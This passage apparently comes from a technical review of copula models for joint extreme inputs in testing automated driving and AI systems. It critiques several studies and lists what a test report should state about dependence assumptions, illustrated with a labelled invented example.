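Reichenbächer and colleagues had an unusually large dataset of about 18 million braking situations from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars. They compared a Gaussian copula with a mixture of normal distributions and with a copula built from such a mixture. In one of their two scenarios, the car ahead suddenly slows down. For that scenario, a standard measure of distance put the Gaussian copula's samples about seven times as far from the real data as samples from the other two models.

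That is a good reason to look beyond the Gaussian copula, but the measure averages over all the data and gives little information about the extremes. The mixtures, like the Gaussian copula, have λ = 0 unless a component is perfectly correlated, although they may follow χ(u) well at the levels in the data. The cars sent a record only when an assistance system detected a critical situation, so a 99% quantile in these data is a quantile among critical situations. To get a failure rate for ordinary driving, a tester would also need to know how common those situations are. The study estimates probabilities but does not run a driving system on the generated scenarios.

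In *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving*, Lotto, Nagler and Radic (2022) fitted a vine copula to four variables (traffic density, speed, waiting time and distance to the nearest car) from drone recordings of a roundabout near Aachen. They drew 5,000 samples from the copula, which looked similar to the real data when plotted. They left the safety analysis for later work and did not report how often the variables were extreme together. The 22 recordings cover only seven to eight hours and contain no accidents, so they could not have provided much evidence about the far tail anyway.

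*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) also proposes drawing test scenarios from fitted distributions, favouring the tails. This is useful, but the tester still needs to know how the parameters depend on each other to work out the weights.

In *Copula-Induced Correntropy for Robust Conjugate Gradient Learning*, Rostami Ghadi, López-Martínez and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on artificial data with three inputs and three outputs. They added noise from a t distribution with 2.2 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.85 to the training targets, then tested on clean data. By the t copula formula, λ is about 0.64 for each pair of outputs, so extreme noise often hit several outputs at once. Their method, which accounts for dependence between the errors, had lower test error than four standard methods that don't.

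But the alternatives did not get noticeably worse as the dependence increased, so the experiment is not evidence that joint extremes in the noise did extra harm. The noise was also in the training data, not in the inputs the network processed after training, and the researchers chose the dependence instead of fitting it to data.

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies copulas to the losses from AI failures. His example is a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. A copula can link the losses at each stage, so that large losses in the warehouse can coincide with large losses in delivery. Because there are few data on AI failures, he borrows distributions from similar processes without AI and adds a small probability of extreme losses. This could help an insurer or a manager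 estimate total losses, but it does not test how any model responds to its inputs.

### What a test report should state

A reader can judge an estimated failure rate only if the report states the assumptions behind the weights. The table lists the main items, with entries for the invented system.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs and data | Glare and rain from the same frames; 10,000 frames, far enough apart to treat as independent |
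| Tails | High glare with heavy rain; low light not tested |
| Thresholds | 99% quantile of each input, with its physical value and the matching severity setting |
| Joint exceedances in the log | 25, out of 100 exceedances for each input; χ(0.99) between 0.17 and 0.33 |
| Dependence model | t copula with ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4 |
| Perturbations | Rain, then glare, then the sensor's brightness limit; number of unreadable frames and how they were scored |
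| Test runs | 10,000, with 10% reserved for joint extremes; largest weight 1.1 |
| Failure rate by group | 0.01% with neither extreme, 0.1% with one, 40% with both |
| Overall failure rate | 0.126% |
| Results under other models | 0.097% with a Gaussian copula, 0.016% if independent, at most 0.410% with the same marginals |

Other operators can combine the failure rates by group with their own weather data if their extremes are about as severe. The same test runs would give a different overall rate for a fleet in a city where glare and rain rarely coincide.

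The report should also give separate counts of joint exceedances in the log and in the test. In this example, the system faced about 1,000 joint extremes in the test, but the estimate of how often they occur is based on 25 in the log. Reporting only the larger number would make the overall failure rate look far more certain than it is.
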